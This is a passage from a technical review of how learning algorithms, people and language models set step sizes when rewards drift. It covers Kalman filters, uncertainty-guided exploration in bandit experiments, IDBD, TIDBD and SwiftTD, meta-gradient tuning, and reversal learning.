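When the drift is small, the best step size is about d/σ. This agrees with the earlier result for jumps of size Δ every L pulls, where the best step size was close to Δ/(σ√L), because Δ/√L is the root-mean-square change per pull. Conversely, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 and payoff noise of 4 points updates as the filter would if the mean moved by about 0.42 points per pull.

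The filter reaches this state quickly. If it starts with an uncertainty of 15.5 points, its gains on the first four pulls of the same machine are 0.94, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.50. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* also notes that the filter's uncertainty settles at a fixed value early in learning, and uses this to explain why its own model, which does not track that uncertainty, performs about as well as the filter. On a single stream of rewards, the filter's advantage over a well-chosen constant step is therefore mostly limited to the first few rewards.

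### When to look at a neglected arm again

With several arms the filter does more, because its uncertainty about an arm grows while the learner pulls the others. The following figures are for a machine in the four-armed task whose estimate was 30 after the last pull:

| Rounds since the last pull | Estimate | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Step size if pulled now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
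| 5 | 31.6 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 33.0 | 8.6 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 35.6 | 11.0 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 0.92 |

If a machine has not been played for 50 rounds, its next payoff replaces nearly all of the Kalman filter's old estimate, whereas a constant step size of 0.5 would still give the old estimate half the weight. The filter also moves the estimate towards the average of 50 while the machine goes unplayed, since a machine that paid poorly a long time ago is probably closer to average now.

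The learner can use this uncertainty to decide when to recheck an arm, for example through a UCB rule with φ√v as the bonus. D-UCB also raises the bonus of a neglected arm, but the rate depends on a forgetting factor that the designer has to tune, while the filter derives it from the drift. If the learner's favourite arm keeps paying 60 and φ = 1, the learner returns to an arm last estimated at 50 after about 43 rounds, and to one last estimated at 30 after about 144. With φ = 2, the waits are 11 and 44 rounds.

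Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, so it needs no φ. An arm last estimated at 50 has about a 4% chance of beating the favourite's draw one round after its last pull, and about 20% after 20 rounds.

Neither rule is optimal here. Daw and colleagues note that the optimal strategy for a restricted class of simpler bandits includes a bonus for uncertainty, but that computing the optimal strategy for their task is intractable.

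### Whether people seek uncertainty

Of the 14 participants in the 2006 experiment, 11 said afterwards that they had occasionally tried the different machines to find out which was currently best. Daw and colleagues fitted three models to the participants' 4,161 choices. All three used Kalman filter estimates and differed only in the choice rule. One used ε-greedy. Another used softmax, which chooses each machine with probability proportional to exp(βm), so a higher estimate makes a machine more likely to be chosen but uncertainty has no effect. The third used softmax with the bonus φ√v added to each estimate.

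Softmax fitted much better than ε-greedy. Its β averaged 0.112, so participants chose a machine about three times as often as another whose estimate was 10 points lower. The bonus did not improve the fit, and the best-fitting φ was 0.0000076. By the model's estimates, 1,515 of the choices (36%) were exploratory, meaning that the participant did not choose the machine with the highest estimate.

The best-fitting drift was about 51 points per round, far above the true value of 2.8. This makes the gain 0.99, so the estimate is almost equal to the machine's last payoff. *Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency*, a study of managers and entrepreneurs on a four-armed task, found a best fit with no payoff noise, which makes the gain exactly 1. Participants in both studies seem to have relied far more on the latest payoff than the filter would with the true settings.

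Daw and colleagues also fitted each person separately, and φ was negative for 8 of the 14, as if they avoided uncertain machines. They suspected that φ reflected a tendency to repeat choices. The filter's uncertainty is always lowest for machines the participant has just chosen, so a habit of repeating choices looks like a dislike of uncertainty. If someone has this habit and also seeks uncertainty, the two effects can cancel out in a model that has only φ to describe them.

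In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues, 2020), 31 men did 300 rounds of the same task on each of three days. They chose the best machine 49% of the time after five rounds and 68% of the time over the whole task. The Kalman filter predicted their choices better than a constant step size with every choice rule the researchers tried. The best model included separate bonuses for uncertainty and for repeating the previous choice. For one representative participant, each point of uncertainty was worth 1.34 points of expected payoff, and repeating the previous choice was worth 4.11 points.

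Chakroun and colleagues report that the same kind of model also fitted the 2006 data best. The missing repetition term therefore probably explains much of the earlier null result. The two analyses also differ in that Chakroun and colleagues fixed the filter's drift and noise in advance, while the 2006 analysis estimated the drift as a free parameter.

In the same study, participants took L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, on one of the three days and a placebo on another. On L-dopa, the share of rounds in which they explored the most uncertain machine was 2.8 percentage points lower than on the placebo, while other exploration did not change noticeably. This would be surprising if all exploration were random noise in people's choices.

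Brain activity has been less useful for settling the question. In the 2006 experiment, the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during exploratory choices. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence that people explore by overriding a tendency to pick the best machine. They thought this fitted poorly with a single score that combines value and uncertainty. Chakroun and colleagues found the same activity in participants whose choices did fit such a score.

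In *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) compared models of how people choose between options whose average rewards change over time. A substantial number of participants seemed to choose each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, as Thompson sampling does. Under this rule, greater uncertainty makes people more likely to choose an option that looks worse than the others, but less likely to choose one that looks better.

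*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* describes a two-armed experiment by Samuel Gershman in which people used a mixture of UCB and Thompson sampling. A larger difference in uncertainty between the arms drew them more toward the less certain arm, and higher total uncertainty made their choices more random. Chakroun and colleagues also tested a term for total uncertainty, but it made their model's predictions slightly worse.

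Reviewers still disagree about whether people seek out uncertain options. *Chasing Unknown Bandits* concludes that bandit experiments support this view. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the evidence mixed and propose that people have two opposing motives, to learn about the unknown and to avoid it because it may be dangerous. The best evidence for an uncertainty bonus comes from tasks that separate uncertainty from reward. In the horizon task of Robert Wilson and colleagues (2014), participants first have to sample the options in a set pattern, so an option can be uncertain without also being the one they liked less.

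The filter may also describe people poorly in harder tasks. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* analysed a two-step task, in which one choice determines which options come next. There, unlike in restless bandits, the filter did not describe people better than a constant step size did, perhaps because tracking so many changing rewards and their uncertainties was too demanding.

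### Language models on the same task

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran large language models on the 300-round task and compared them with Chakroun and colleagues' 31 participants on placebo. In each round, the model chose a machine after receiving a prompt that listed all its earlier choices and rewards. The prompt described the rewards as uncertain over time but did not mention that the machines' means would drift. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, along with three that can reason at length before answering: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each configuration was run 15 times.

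People had the lowest regret. Models that answered without reasoning had much higher regret, and their fitted φ was negative, so they tended to avoid uncertain machines. Reasoning lowered regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the human level. But even the reasoning models showed almost no preference for uncertain machines. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no systematic difference.

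The models seem to struggle with changing rewards, since they did well when rewards were fixed. In two-armed games of ten rounds with fixed means, people chose the arm that looked best 89% of the time and the models did so 84–96% of the time. The differences in total regret were about as large as the regret from one wrong choice. In the four-armed task, the rate at which the models chose the machine that looked best peaked around round 50 and then fell. UCB showed a similar early peak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both the models and UCB commit too early, as if the rewards were fixed, and adjust only after many payoffs have shown otherwise.

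People also beat UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, but this is a weak comparison because the versions in the experiment weight all past rewards equally and so don't allow for drift. The results therefore do not show how people or language models would compare with D-UCB or a Kalman filter with the right settings. The language-model results also apply only to models from 2024 and 2025.

### When the assumed drift is wrong

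The designer of a Kalman filter has to supply the payoff noise, the drift, the pull and the value it pulls towards, as well as a starting estimate and its uncertainty. The drift is usually the hardest to know. For a pure random walk and an arm that the learner pulls in every round, the long-run average squared error just before each payoff is

(κ²σ² + d²) / (κ(2 − κ)),

where κ is the resting gain from the assumed drift and d is the true drift. With the four-armed task's noise and drift, a tenfold mistake has these effects:

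| Drift the designer supplies | Resulting step size | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.07 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (correct) | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 4.8 |

Assuming too little drift nearly doubles the error, while assuming too much increases it by only about a fifth. People who rely almost entirely on the last payoff therefore lose little accuracy on a machine they choose every round. When rewards change more slowly, the two mistakes increase the error by about the same amount. If the true drift is a tenth of the noise, misjudging it tenfold in either direction slightly more than doubles the typical error.

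A wrong drift value also distorts the uncertainty that the learner uses to decide when to check an arm. Without the pull towards 50, if the designer sets the drift to 0.28, the filter's uncertainty about an arm left alone for 20 rounds is 1.6 points when it should be about 13. Any bonus based on it would be far too small to bring the learner back to that arm.

Confusing variances with standard deviations has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise values 4 and 2.8 as variances and use the same numbers in their filter, but in the original task they are standard deviations. If their code follows that description, the filter's uncertainty about neglected machines is about 40% too small, and φ has to be about 1.7 times too large to compensate. Their regret comparison would not change, because it does not use the filter.

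The drift variance can be hard to choose when rewards change in steps. *Beyond reward learning deficits*, a study of decision-making in early psychosis, used a three-armed task in which reward probabilities change by 0.1 with a frequency of 0.1. If that means one change per arm every ten rounds, the average squared change is 0.001 per round. The researchers fixed the filter's drift variance at 0.1 and its noise variance at 0.25. Before allowing for decay, the formula for the resting gain gives a step size of about 0.46 with these values, while a drift variance of 0.001 would give 0.06.

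Even with the right average drift, the filter handles sudden jumps badly because the update for v does not include the reward. A payoff far from the estimate reduces the filter's uncertainty by as much as one that matches it. This matters little in the four-armed task, where the step size of 0.5 reduces a 40-point gap to 1.3 within five pulls. But if the designer expected a nearly constant mean and set the drift to a hundredth of the noise, the step size would be 0.01. The estimate would then take about 70 pulls to cover half of a 40-point jump, which is ten times the payoff noise. If the jump happened in an arm the learner was not pulling, the learner would not return to that arm any sooner.

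The designer can set the drift to match the average size of the jumps, but the estimate is then noisier between jumps. Suppose a machine's mean jumps by 40 points every 1,000 rounds. The matching drift is 1.26 points per round, which gives a step size of 0.27. After a jump, the estimate closes more than half of the gap in three pulls, but between jumps it has a typical error of about 1.6 points. A plain average that restarted at each jump would have an error of about 0.13 after 1,000 rounds. A change detector allows such restarts. Later sections describe learners that raise their step size after surprising rewards.

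One drift value may also be wrong for some arms. In the six-armed task of *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, the payoff probabilities of the red arms jump more often than those of the blue arms. A filter with a single drift value would adapt too slowly to the red arms, too quickly to the blue arms, or both.

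## Step sizes that tune themselves in temporal-difference learning

The best constant step size depends on how noisy the rewards are and how fast they change. The Kalman filter needs both quantities as inputs to compute its gain. An algorithm can instead adjust the step size using its own prediction errors, because an estimate that lags behind its target repeatedly produces errors of the same sign. Much of the work on such algorithms concerns TD learning, although the classical theory of TD learning recommends shrinking the step size to zero.

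### Converging or tracking

For step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, …, the standard convergence conditions from the start of this report are

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

The first condition ensures that the updates can close any initial gap. The sequence 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … violates it, so even without noise, the gap never shrinks below (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)… = 1/2 of its original size. The second condition limits noise. Each update adds noise variance in proportion to the square of its step size, so if the squares have a finite sum, the noise from late updates becomes negligible.

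The squared step sizes can have a finite sum only if the step sizes approach zero, so the conditions exclude every rule that would still respond to a breakpoint at a fixed speed late in a run.

Most recent convergence theory for TD learning assumes that the environment does not change. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that published analyses use step sizes ranging from order 1/t to order 1/√t. The schedules with the fastest guarantees depend on an eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which the user rarely knows. Kobeissi and Berthier, in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid this problem by using a constant step size and averaging all the estimates. Their method's squared error shrinks like 1/k after k updates. But the average gives the oldest estimate as much weight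 as the newest, so after a breakpoint it would adapt about as slowly as a sample average of rewards. *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) uses a step size that shrinks exponentially, so its estimates also can't adjust much to late changes.

### IDBD line by line

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, took drifting tasks as the natural test for a learner that tunes its own step sizes. His algorithm, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta or IDBD, predicts a target as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the current situation:

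prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The prediction error δ is the target minus the prediction. The constant-step average from the start of this report is the special case with a single feature that always equals 1. IDBD gives every feature its own step size αᵢ and stores it as a logarithm, βᵢ. After each observation, it computes δ and then runs four lines for each feature:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

αᵢ ← exp(βᵢ)

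wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ · max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢδxᵢ

The line for wᵢ is the ordinary update, with a separate step size for each feature. The line for hᵢ maintains a memory trace, a decaying sum of the feature's past weight updates. The decay factor 1 − αᵢxᵢ² is the share of an earlier change that remains after the latest update. This makes hᵢ approximate how much wᵢ would differ, per unit increase in βᵢ, if βᵢ had been slightly higher all along.

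The line for βᵢ compares the latest update with that trace. If δxᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign, the weight is still moving in the same direction as before, so larger steps would have brought it there sooner, and βᵢ rises. If the signs differ, earlier updates overshot, and βᵢ falls. The constant θ, called the meta step size, sets how fast βᵢ changes. Working with logarithms keeps every step size positive and means that adding a given amount to βᵢ always multiplies αᵢ by the same factor.

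When a single mean follows a random walk, this rule pushes the step size towards the Kalman filter's resting gain. At that gain, successive prediction errors are uncorrelated, so β has no tendency to rise or fall. If the step size is smaller, errors tend to repeat their sign, which raises β, and if it is larger, they tend to alternate, which lowers β. In the four-armed task without the pull towards 50, IDBD with a small θ would therefore hover around a step size of 0.50 without being given the size of the drift or the noise. Sutton reports that IDBD found the optimal rates on particular drifting tasks and beat ordinary learning with fixed rates.

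### A drifting feature and an irrelevant one

Suppose feature 1 always equals 1 and feature 2 alternates between 1 and −1. The target is 1 at the first observation and rises by 1 each time, so the correct weight for feature 1 keeps rising. Feature 2 is irrelevant. Both weights start at 0, both step sizes start at 0.1, and θ is 0.1.

| Observation | Target | Feature 2 | Error δ | Step size for feature 1 | Step size for feature 2 |
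|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2.00 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.79 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 3.56 | 0.136 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.05 | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 6 | −1 | 4.28 | 0.399 | 0.077 |

At the second observation, both memory traces are 0.1 from the first update. For feature 1, β rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02. Feature 2 has changed sign, so its β falls by the same amount. The first β keeps rising and the second keeps falling because the updates to the first weight are always positive, while those to the second alternate in sign. By the seventh observation, the error is 3.5, compared with 5.4 if both step sizes had stayed at 0.1.

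At that observation, the step size for feature 1 jumps to 1.02. Together, the two step sizes now move the prediction by 109% of the error, from 3.48 to 7.33, past the target of 7. If the target then stays at 7, the next error is −0.09. This error and feature 1's trace have opposite signs, so the step size for feature 1 drops to 0.99.

The overshoot was small here, but a step size that grows geometrically can soon make the weights diverge. Sutton originally suggested limiting each change in β to ±2 and capping the step sizes, which gives the user two more thresholds to choose.

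Optimizers such as RMSProp and Adam also adapt a step size for each weight, but they divide by the typical size of recent gradients and do not test whether earlier updates helped. Degris and colleagues compared Adam with IDBD on regression problems that changed over time and found that only IDBD learned to assign credit to the right features. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) adds that second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss to choose their steps, assume a fixed loss and so may do badly when the target drifts.

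Step-size tuning can also matter when the environment is fixed. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* applied IDBD to a small constructed problem that favours tracking, and tuning had a large long-term effect. The effect was small on a comparable problem that favours convergence.

### When the target is itself a learned value

IDBD assumes that the learner observes the correct target after each prediction. In TD learning, the target includes the stored value of the next state. The same weights usually produce both that value and the prediction, so an update can change the target along with the prediction.

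Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning*, extended IDBD to this case under the name TIDBD, in two versions. The semi-gradient version treats the target as fixed and keeps IDBD's rule for β, with δ now the TD error. The ordinary-gradient version includes the update's effect on the target:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδ(xᵢ − γxᵢ′)hᵢ,

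where xᵢ′ is the feature's value in the next state and γ is the discount factor. If a feature equals 1 in both states and γ is 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.01, so its step size hardly changes. The semi-gradient version would use a factor of 1.

TIDBD also works with eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recently active features so that one error can update the value estimates of states visited several steps earlier. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the record fades. With λ = 0, each error updates only the current state's estimate.

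Updates still depend on stored values when the step size tunes itself. In the earlier example of a key and an emptied chest, with λ = 0, the error for holding the key is zero on the first trip after the change, so its value and step size both stay the same. A later section covers this delay.

Kearney and colleagues first tested TIDBD with an agent moving at random through a 5 × 5 grid, in 30 trials of 15,000 steps. The grid did not change, and all states shared one step size. With an initial step size of 0.05, the best fixed value, the semi-gradient version learned fastest but ended with a higher error than ordinary TD. The ordinary-gradient version matched TD's final error but was more sensitive to θ. At every other initial value, some setting of θ improved on the fixed step size. With an initial value of 0.5, TD could not learn, while both versions of TIDBD reduced the step size and recovered.

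A second test used 24 recordings of four people controlling a robot arm with signals from their upper-arm muscles. The learner had to predict the gripper's future position. The task changed as the users improved and, in half of the recordings, as the control system adapted to them. Plain TIDBD did better than a version with one shared step size but did not consistently match TD with a well-tuned fixed step size. AutoTIDBD, which also normalizes the updates of β and limits overshooting, had an error as low as or lower than tuned TD's.

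To see whether the step sizes reflected each feature's relevance, the researchers replaced a quarter of the features with random noise. By the end, every noisy feature had a smaller step size than every ordinary feature.

### Limiting the size of an update

Overshooting is a particular danger when many features are active at once, because each feature's weight is updated using the whole error. Suppose nine features equal 1 and each has a step size of 0.5. An error of 1 then moves the prediction by 4.5, which leaves an error of −3.5. If the same situation recurs with the same target, the next errors are 12.25 and −42.9, and the weights diverge. In the robot-arm experiment, nine features were active at a time and every step size started at 1/9, so the first update removed the whole error.

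For linear predictions, the fraction of an error that one update removes is

E = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ²,

and overshooting begins when E exceeds 1. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024), in *SwiftTD*, call E the rate of learning and cap it, by default at 0.5. Whenever E is above the cap, their algorithm multiplies all step sizes in that update by 0.5/E. In the nine-feature example, each step size falls from 0.5 to 0.056, and the error falls from 1 to 0.5. SwiftTD also permanently shrinks the stored step sizes of the active features, by about 10% by default, because hitting the cap is a sign that they have grown too large.

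TIDBD tunes step sizes using the one-step TD error, even when eligibility traces spread updates over many steps. Javed and colleagues argue that it can then fail to raise the step size of a useful feature. Their algorithm, SwiftTD, instead uses the λ-return, a weighted average of targets computed over one, two, three and more steps.

SwiftTD also divides θ by the feature's current step size. This matters when rewards change, because IDBD's trace hᵢ contains updates scaled by αᵢ. With θ = 0.01 and a feature equal to 1, two successive errors of 1 raise IDBD's β by 0.001 if the step size is 0.1, but by only 0.00001 if it has shrunk to 0.001. IDBD is therefore slow to respond to a change after a long quiet period. With SwiftTD's division, β would rise by about 0.01 in both cases.

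In the main test, the learner predicted the future rewards of trained agents playing Atari games, using 112,916 features. Each run lasted 216,000 steps, or two hours of play. SwiftTD's error was no higher than that of True Online TD(λ), the fixed-step algorithm it builds on, in any game, and it was ten times lower in some. Removing step-size tuning made the results worse in all but one game. Removing the cap made them worse in most games and made the learner diverge in Frostbite and Hero at every setting tried.

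The researchers tuned both algorithms separately for each game. They describe the number of settings as equal, but in the linear experiments the values they list give 120 combinations for SwiftTD and 60 for True Online TD(λ). The extra settings might explain a small advantage for SwiftTD, but are unlikely to explain a tenfold one. The more important limitation is that the game rules and the agents playing were fixed, so the experiment shows that SwiftTD learns accurate predictions quickly but does not test how it responds to a change in rewards.

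*Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) prevents overshooting in another way, by replacing α with α/(1 + α‖x‖²), where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. In the nine-feature example, this gives each feature a step size of 0.5/5.5, or 0.091, so the update removes 82% of the error. The fraction removed always stays below 1 without a cap, but the user still chooses α.

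### Differentiating through an update

IDBD is an early meta-gradient method. Such methods apply an ordinary update using one batch of data, measure the updated learner's performance on another, and use calculus to work out how changing a setting of the update would have affected that performance.

The calculation is short for a running average. Let Q be the estimate and r₁ the next reward, so that the updated estimate is Q′ = Q + α(r₁ − Q). The squared error on the following reward, r₂, is (r₂ − Q′)². Half of its derivative with respect to α is

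−(r₂ − Q′)(r₁ − Q),

so the method raises α when two successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when they differ. If the estimate is 10, α is 0.1 and both rewards are 20, the errors are 10 and 9, and α rises. If the second reward is 5, the errors are 10 and −6, and α falls. IDBD uses the same comparison, but its memory trace also includes older updates.

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to tune the discount factor γ and the parameter λ while an agent learned. Both affect the target of each value update, so the method can calculate how a slightly higher γ would have changed the agent's weights and whether that change would have improved its results on other experience. The measure of improvement needs a fixed reference discount factor, because otherwise a learner tuned for prediction accuracy could reduce its error by choosing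 γ = 0 and predicting only the next reward.

The researchers added the method to IMPALA, a deep reinforcement learning system, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The median scores below are percentages of a human reference score, for games that started from positions human players had reached.

| Fixed or reference discount factor | No tuning | Tuning γ | Tuning γ and λ |
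|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144% | 233% | 222% |
| 0.995 | 212% | 268% | 293% |

Tuning helped most when the original discount factor γ was poor. Changing γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 produced much of the gain. The choice of reference still mattered when the agent tuned γ.

Tuning γ also makes value estimates outdated, because they were learned for the previous γ. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the current γ to the network as an input, so that it could learn values for different settings of γ. Without this input, the median score with a reference γ of 0.995 was 183%, compared with 212% for the agent without tuning.

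*AdaGamma* (2026), which lets the discount factor γ differ between states, bounds this kind of error. Suppose rewards are at most 1, there is no bonus for random behaviour, γ is at most 0.99, and the policy stays fixed. If no state's γ changes by more than η per update, exact one-step updates leave a long-run value error of at most about 1,000,000η. Values can reach 100 in this setting, and to guarantee an error below 1, γ can change by no more than about a millionth per update. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows how slowly γ may have to change for the value estimates to keep up.

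*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) tests changes in the environment, which the Atari games do not test, and lets the tuned settings depend on contextual information such as rewards. A learner can then reuse a setting that worked in similar conditions, without tuning it again step by step. In one reported comparison, all the meta-gradient methods did significantly better than a baseline with fixed settings, and the version with reward information did best.

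### Why the tuning is short-sighted

Xu and colleagues counted only a setting's immediate effect on the weights, although their method can also include effects carried over from earlier updates. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most methods that tune themselves during a single run look ahead by only one update, and some that look further have performed better.

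Looking only one update ahead can favour steps that are much too small. Suppose one step size α serves two weights. The first weight is already correct, but noise disturbs it, so one update adds α² to the expected squared error. The second weight is wrong and contributes an error of 1, but it learns slowly, and each update closes only a fraction 0.01α of its gap. After one update, the expected squared error is

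α² + (1 − 0.01α)²,

which is smallest when α is about 0.01. After 1,000 updates with the same α, it is about

α/(2 − α) + (1 − 0.01α)²⁰⁰⁰,

which is smallest when α is about 0.175. The long-run choice reduces the error to 0.13, while the short-sighted one leaves it at 0.82. A small step avoids noise immediately, but the benefit of a large step accumulates over hundreds of updates.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, call this short-horizon bias. They analysed it on a similar noisy problem and then tested it on standard neural-network benchmarks. Even with a 100-step horizon, the tuning chose learning rates too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

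The problem is less severe for IDBD because each weight has its own step size, so a weight that learns slowly can take large steps while a noisy one takes small steps. For a single estimate of a drifting mean, the step size that gives the best prediction of the next reward is also the best one to keep using. Deep networks are more prone to the problem because they have many weights that learn at different speeds and often share one learning rate.

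Newer methods still make the one-step approximation. *AMFT* (2025) tunes the balance between imitation and exploration when fine-tuning language models, and lists inherent short-sightedness as a limitation. To keep training stable, it adds a separate fast signal based on how random the model's choices are. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tunes a coefficient through a single gradient step, using one small batch for the update and another for the evaluation.

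### What the user still has to choose

A method that tunes the step size needs a meta step size, θ, so it helps only if θ is easier to choose than the step size itself. Kearney and colleagues predicted the velocity, position and load of five motors on the robot arm. The best θ for plain TIDBD differed from signal to signal. AutoTIDBD worked over a much wider range of θ, and roughly the same range suited all the signals, but it also diverged when θ was high enough.

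SwiftTD still requires the user to set an initial step size, a meta step size, a cap, a decay factor and λ. Some of these have sensible defaults, but Javed and colleagues searched over all of them. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) extends the method from predicting rewards to choosing actions. On its benchmark, performance improved as the meta step size increased, and step-size decay helped when the initial step sizes were too large. A user may therefore be able to start with step sizes that are too large and let the algorithm reduce them, though the evidence comes from one family of tasks.

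*Learning to Forget* (2026) tunes weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero at each update and so gradually erases what the learner has stored. In its test, a network tracked the outputs of another network, some of which changed quickly, some slowly and some not at all. Adaptive decay reduced the error for all three groups compared with fixed decay. The researchers still used a grid search to set the step size and the initial decay, and had to choose a meta step size for the decay.

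*ULTHO* (2025) chooses an agent's settings using a sliding window of the returns the agent earned with them, rather than meta-gradients. This works without access to the agent's gradients, but someone has to choose the window length.

A tuned step size also needs new data, since the update multiplies the step size by a prediction error. In a table with a separate value for each state, neither a state's value nor its step size changes if the agent no longer visits that state and no trace from earlier visits remains. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* extends its tracking analysis to TD learning with changing rewards and transitions by assuming that a simulator can sample from every state and that the long-run share of time spent in each state does not change. If the learner knows these shares, extra simulated runs can provide the observations needed to tune the step size,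 and the paper calculates how many more samples that takes. An agent without such a simulator has to get those observations by acting.

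## Reversal learning: how fast learned values switch

A learner that tunes its step size well takes larger steps when rewards change often. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the reversal learning task to study whether people and animals do the same. The task is a two-armed bandit with abrupt breakpoints. One option gives a reward on, say, 80% of trials (rounds) and the other on 20%. These probabilities later swap without notice, and they may swap back.

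In many versions of the task, the learner's success triggers the swap. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes an experiment in which mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. The spouts swapped roles once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards in the last 15 steps.

Researchers call such a threshold a criterion. Trials to criterion are the number of trials the learner needs to reach it after a swap, and errors to criterion are the number of wrong choices it makes before reaching it. Perseverative errors are choices of the old option after it stops being the better one. A learner that leaves the old option at once but then wavers makes few perseverative errors but still needs many trials to reach the criterion.

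### One reversal with two step sizes

Suppose that exactly one of two options, A and B, pays on each trial, and the learner sees which. It then needs only one estimate, q, of the probability that A pays, and it picks A whenever q is above 0.5. A pays on 80% of trials until the options swap after trial 4, and on 20% afterwards. Here are two step sizes on the same outcomes, both starting from q = 0.8:

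| Trial | Option that pays | q and choice, step size 0.1 | q and choice, step size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80, A | 0.80, A |
| 2 | B | 0.82, A | 0.90, A |
| 3 | A | 0.74, A | 0.45, B (error) |
| 4 | A | 0.76, A | 0.73, A |
| 5 (after the swap) | B | 0.79, A (error) | 0.86, A (error) |
| 6 | B | 0.71, A (error) | 0.43, B |
| 7 | A | 0.64, A (error) | 0.22, B |
| 8 | B | 0.67, A (error) | 0.61, A (error) |
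| 9 | B | 0.61, A (error) | 0.30, B |
| 10 | B | 0.55, A (error) | 0.15, B |
| 11 | B | 0.49, B | 0.08, B |

With the small step size, the learner makes six perseverative errors in a row. With the large step size, it leaves A after one, but it also switches in response to chance outcomes, moving to B too early after trial 2 and back to A after trial 7.

With a step size of 0.5, q is below 0.5 exactly when the last outcome went against A, so the learner always chooses the option that the last outcome favored. While the options stay the same, it picks the worse one on 20% of trials. With a step size of 0.1, it does so on only about 0.2% of trials. If the options swap every 100 trials, the learner makes about 21 errors per period with the larger step size and about eight with the smaller. If they swap every ten trials, it makes about 2.6 errors per period with the larger step size and about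 4.5 with the smaller.

In the standard task, the learner sees only the reward from its own choice, which makes switching harder. Suppose it stores 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B when the options swap. A now gives a reward 20% of the time, so A's expected estimate falls towards 0.2 but never below B's outdated estimate of 0.2. The learner switches to B only if it explores or if a run of unrewarded choices pushes A's estimate below 0.2. Starting from 0.8 with a step size of 0.1, that would take 14 unrewarded choices in a row.

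### People learn faster when payoffs change often

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their step size to how often reward probabilities change. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, exactly one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the probabilities switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first. The screen also showed how much each colour would pay if correct. These amounts varied at random, so people often picked the less likely colour for a bigger prize.

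The researchers fitted a constant step size to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. People used larger steps in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first (paired t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). This difference is in the right direction, because the best step size for swaps of this size every 35 trials is about 0.25 by the earlier formula for jumps, whereas the best step keeps shrinking in a phase without changes.

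The researchers compared people with a Bayesian learner that estimates the payoff probability, its volatility and how much the volatility itself changes. A run of surprising outcomes raises the learner's volatility estimate, so it gives more weight to the next outcome. Its step sizes, measured in the same way as people's, were within one standard error of theirs. It also predicted people's choices better than a rule with a separate fitted step size for each person in each phase. The difference in choices predicted was small, 87% against 86%, but the Bayesian learner had no fitted learning parameters and the other rule had 36.

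*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* also found that step sizes increase with volatility, averaging 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. But *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no difference between stable and volatile blocks when it estimated a step size for every trial and averaged these within each type of block. One possible reason it gives is that the volatile phase in Behrens and colleagues' design is longer than the stable one. The effect is probably real, but it seems to depend on how researchers measure it.

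### Noise that looks like change

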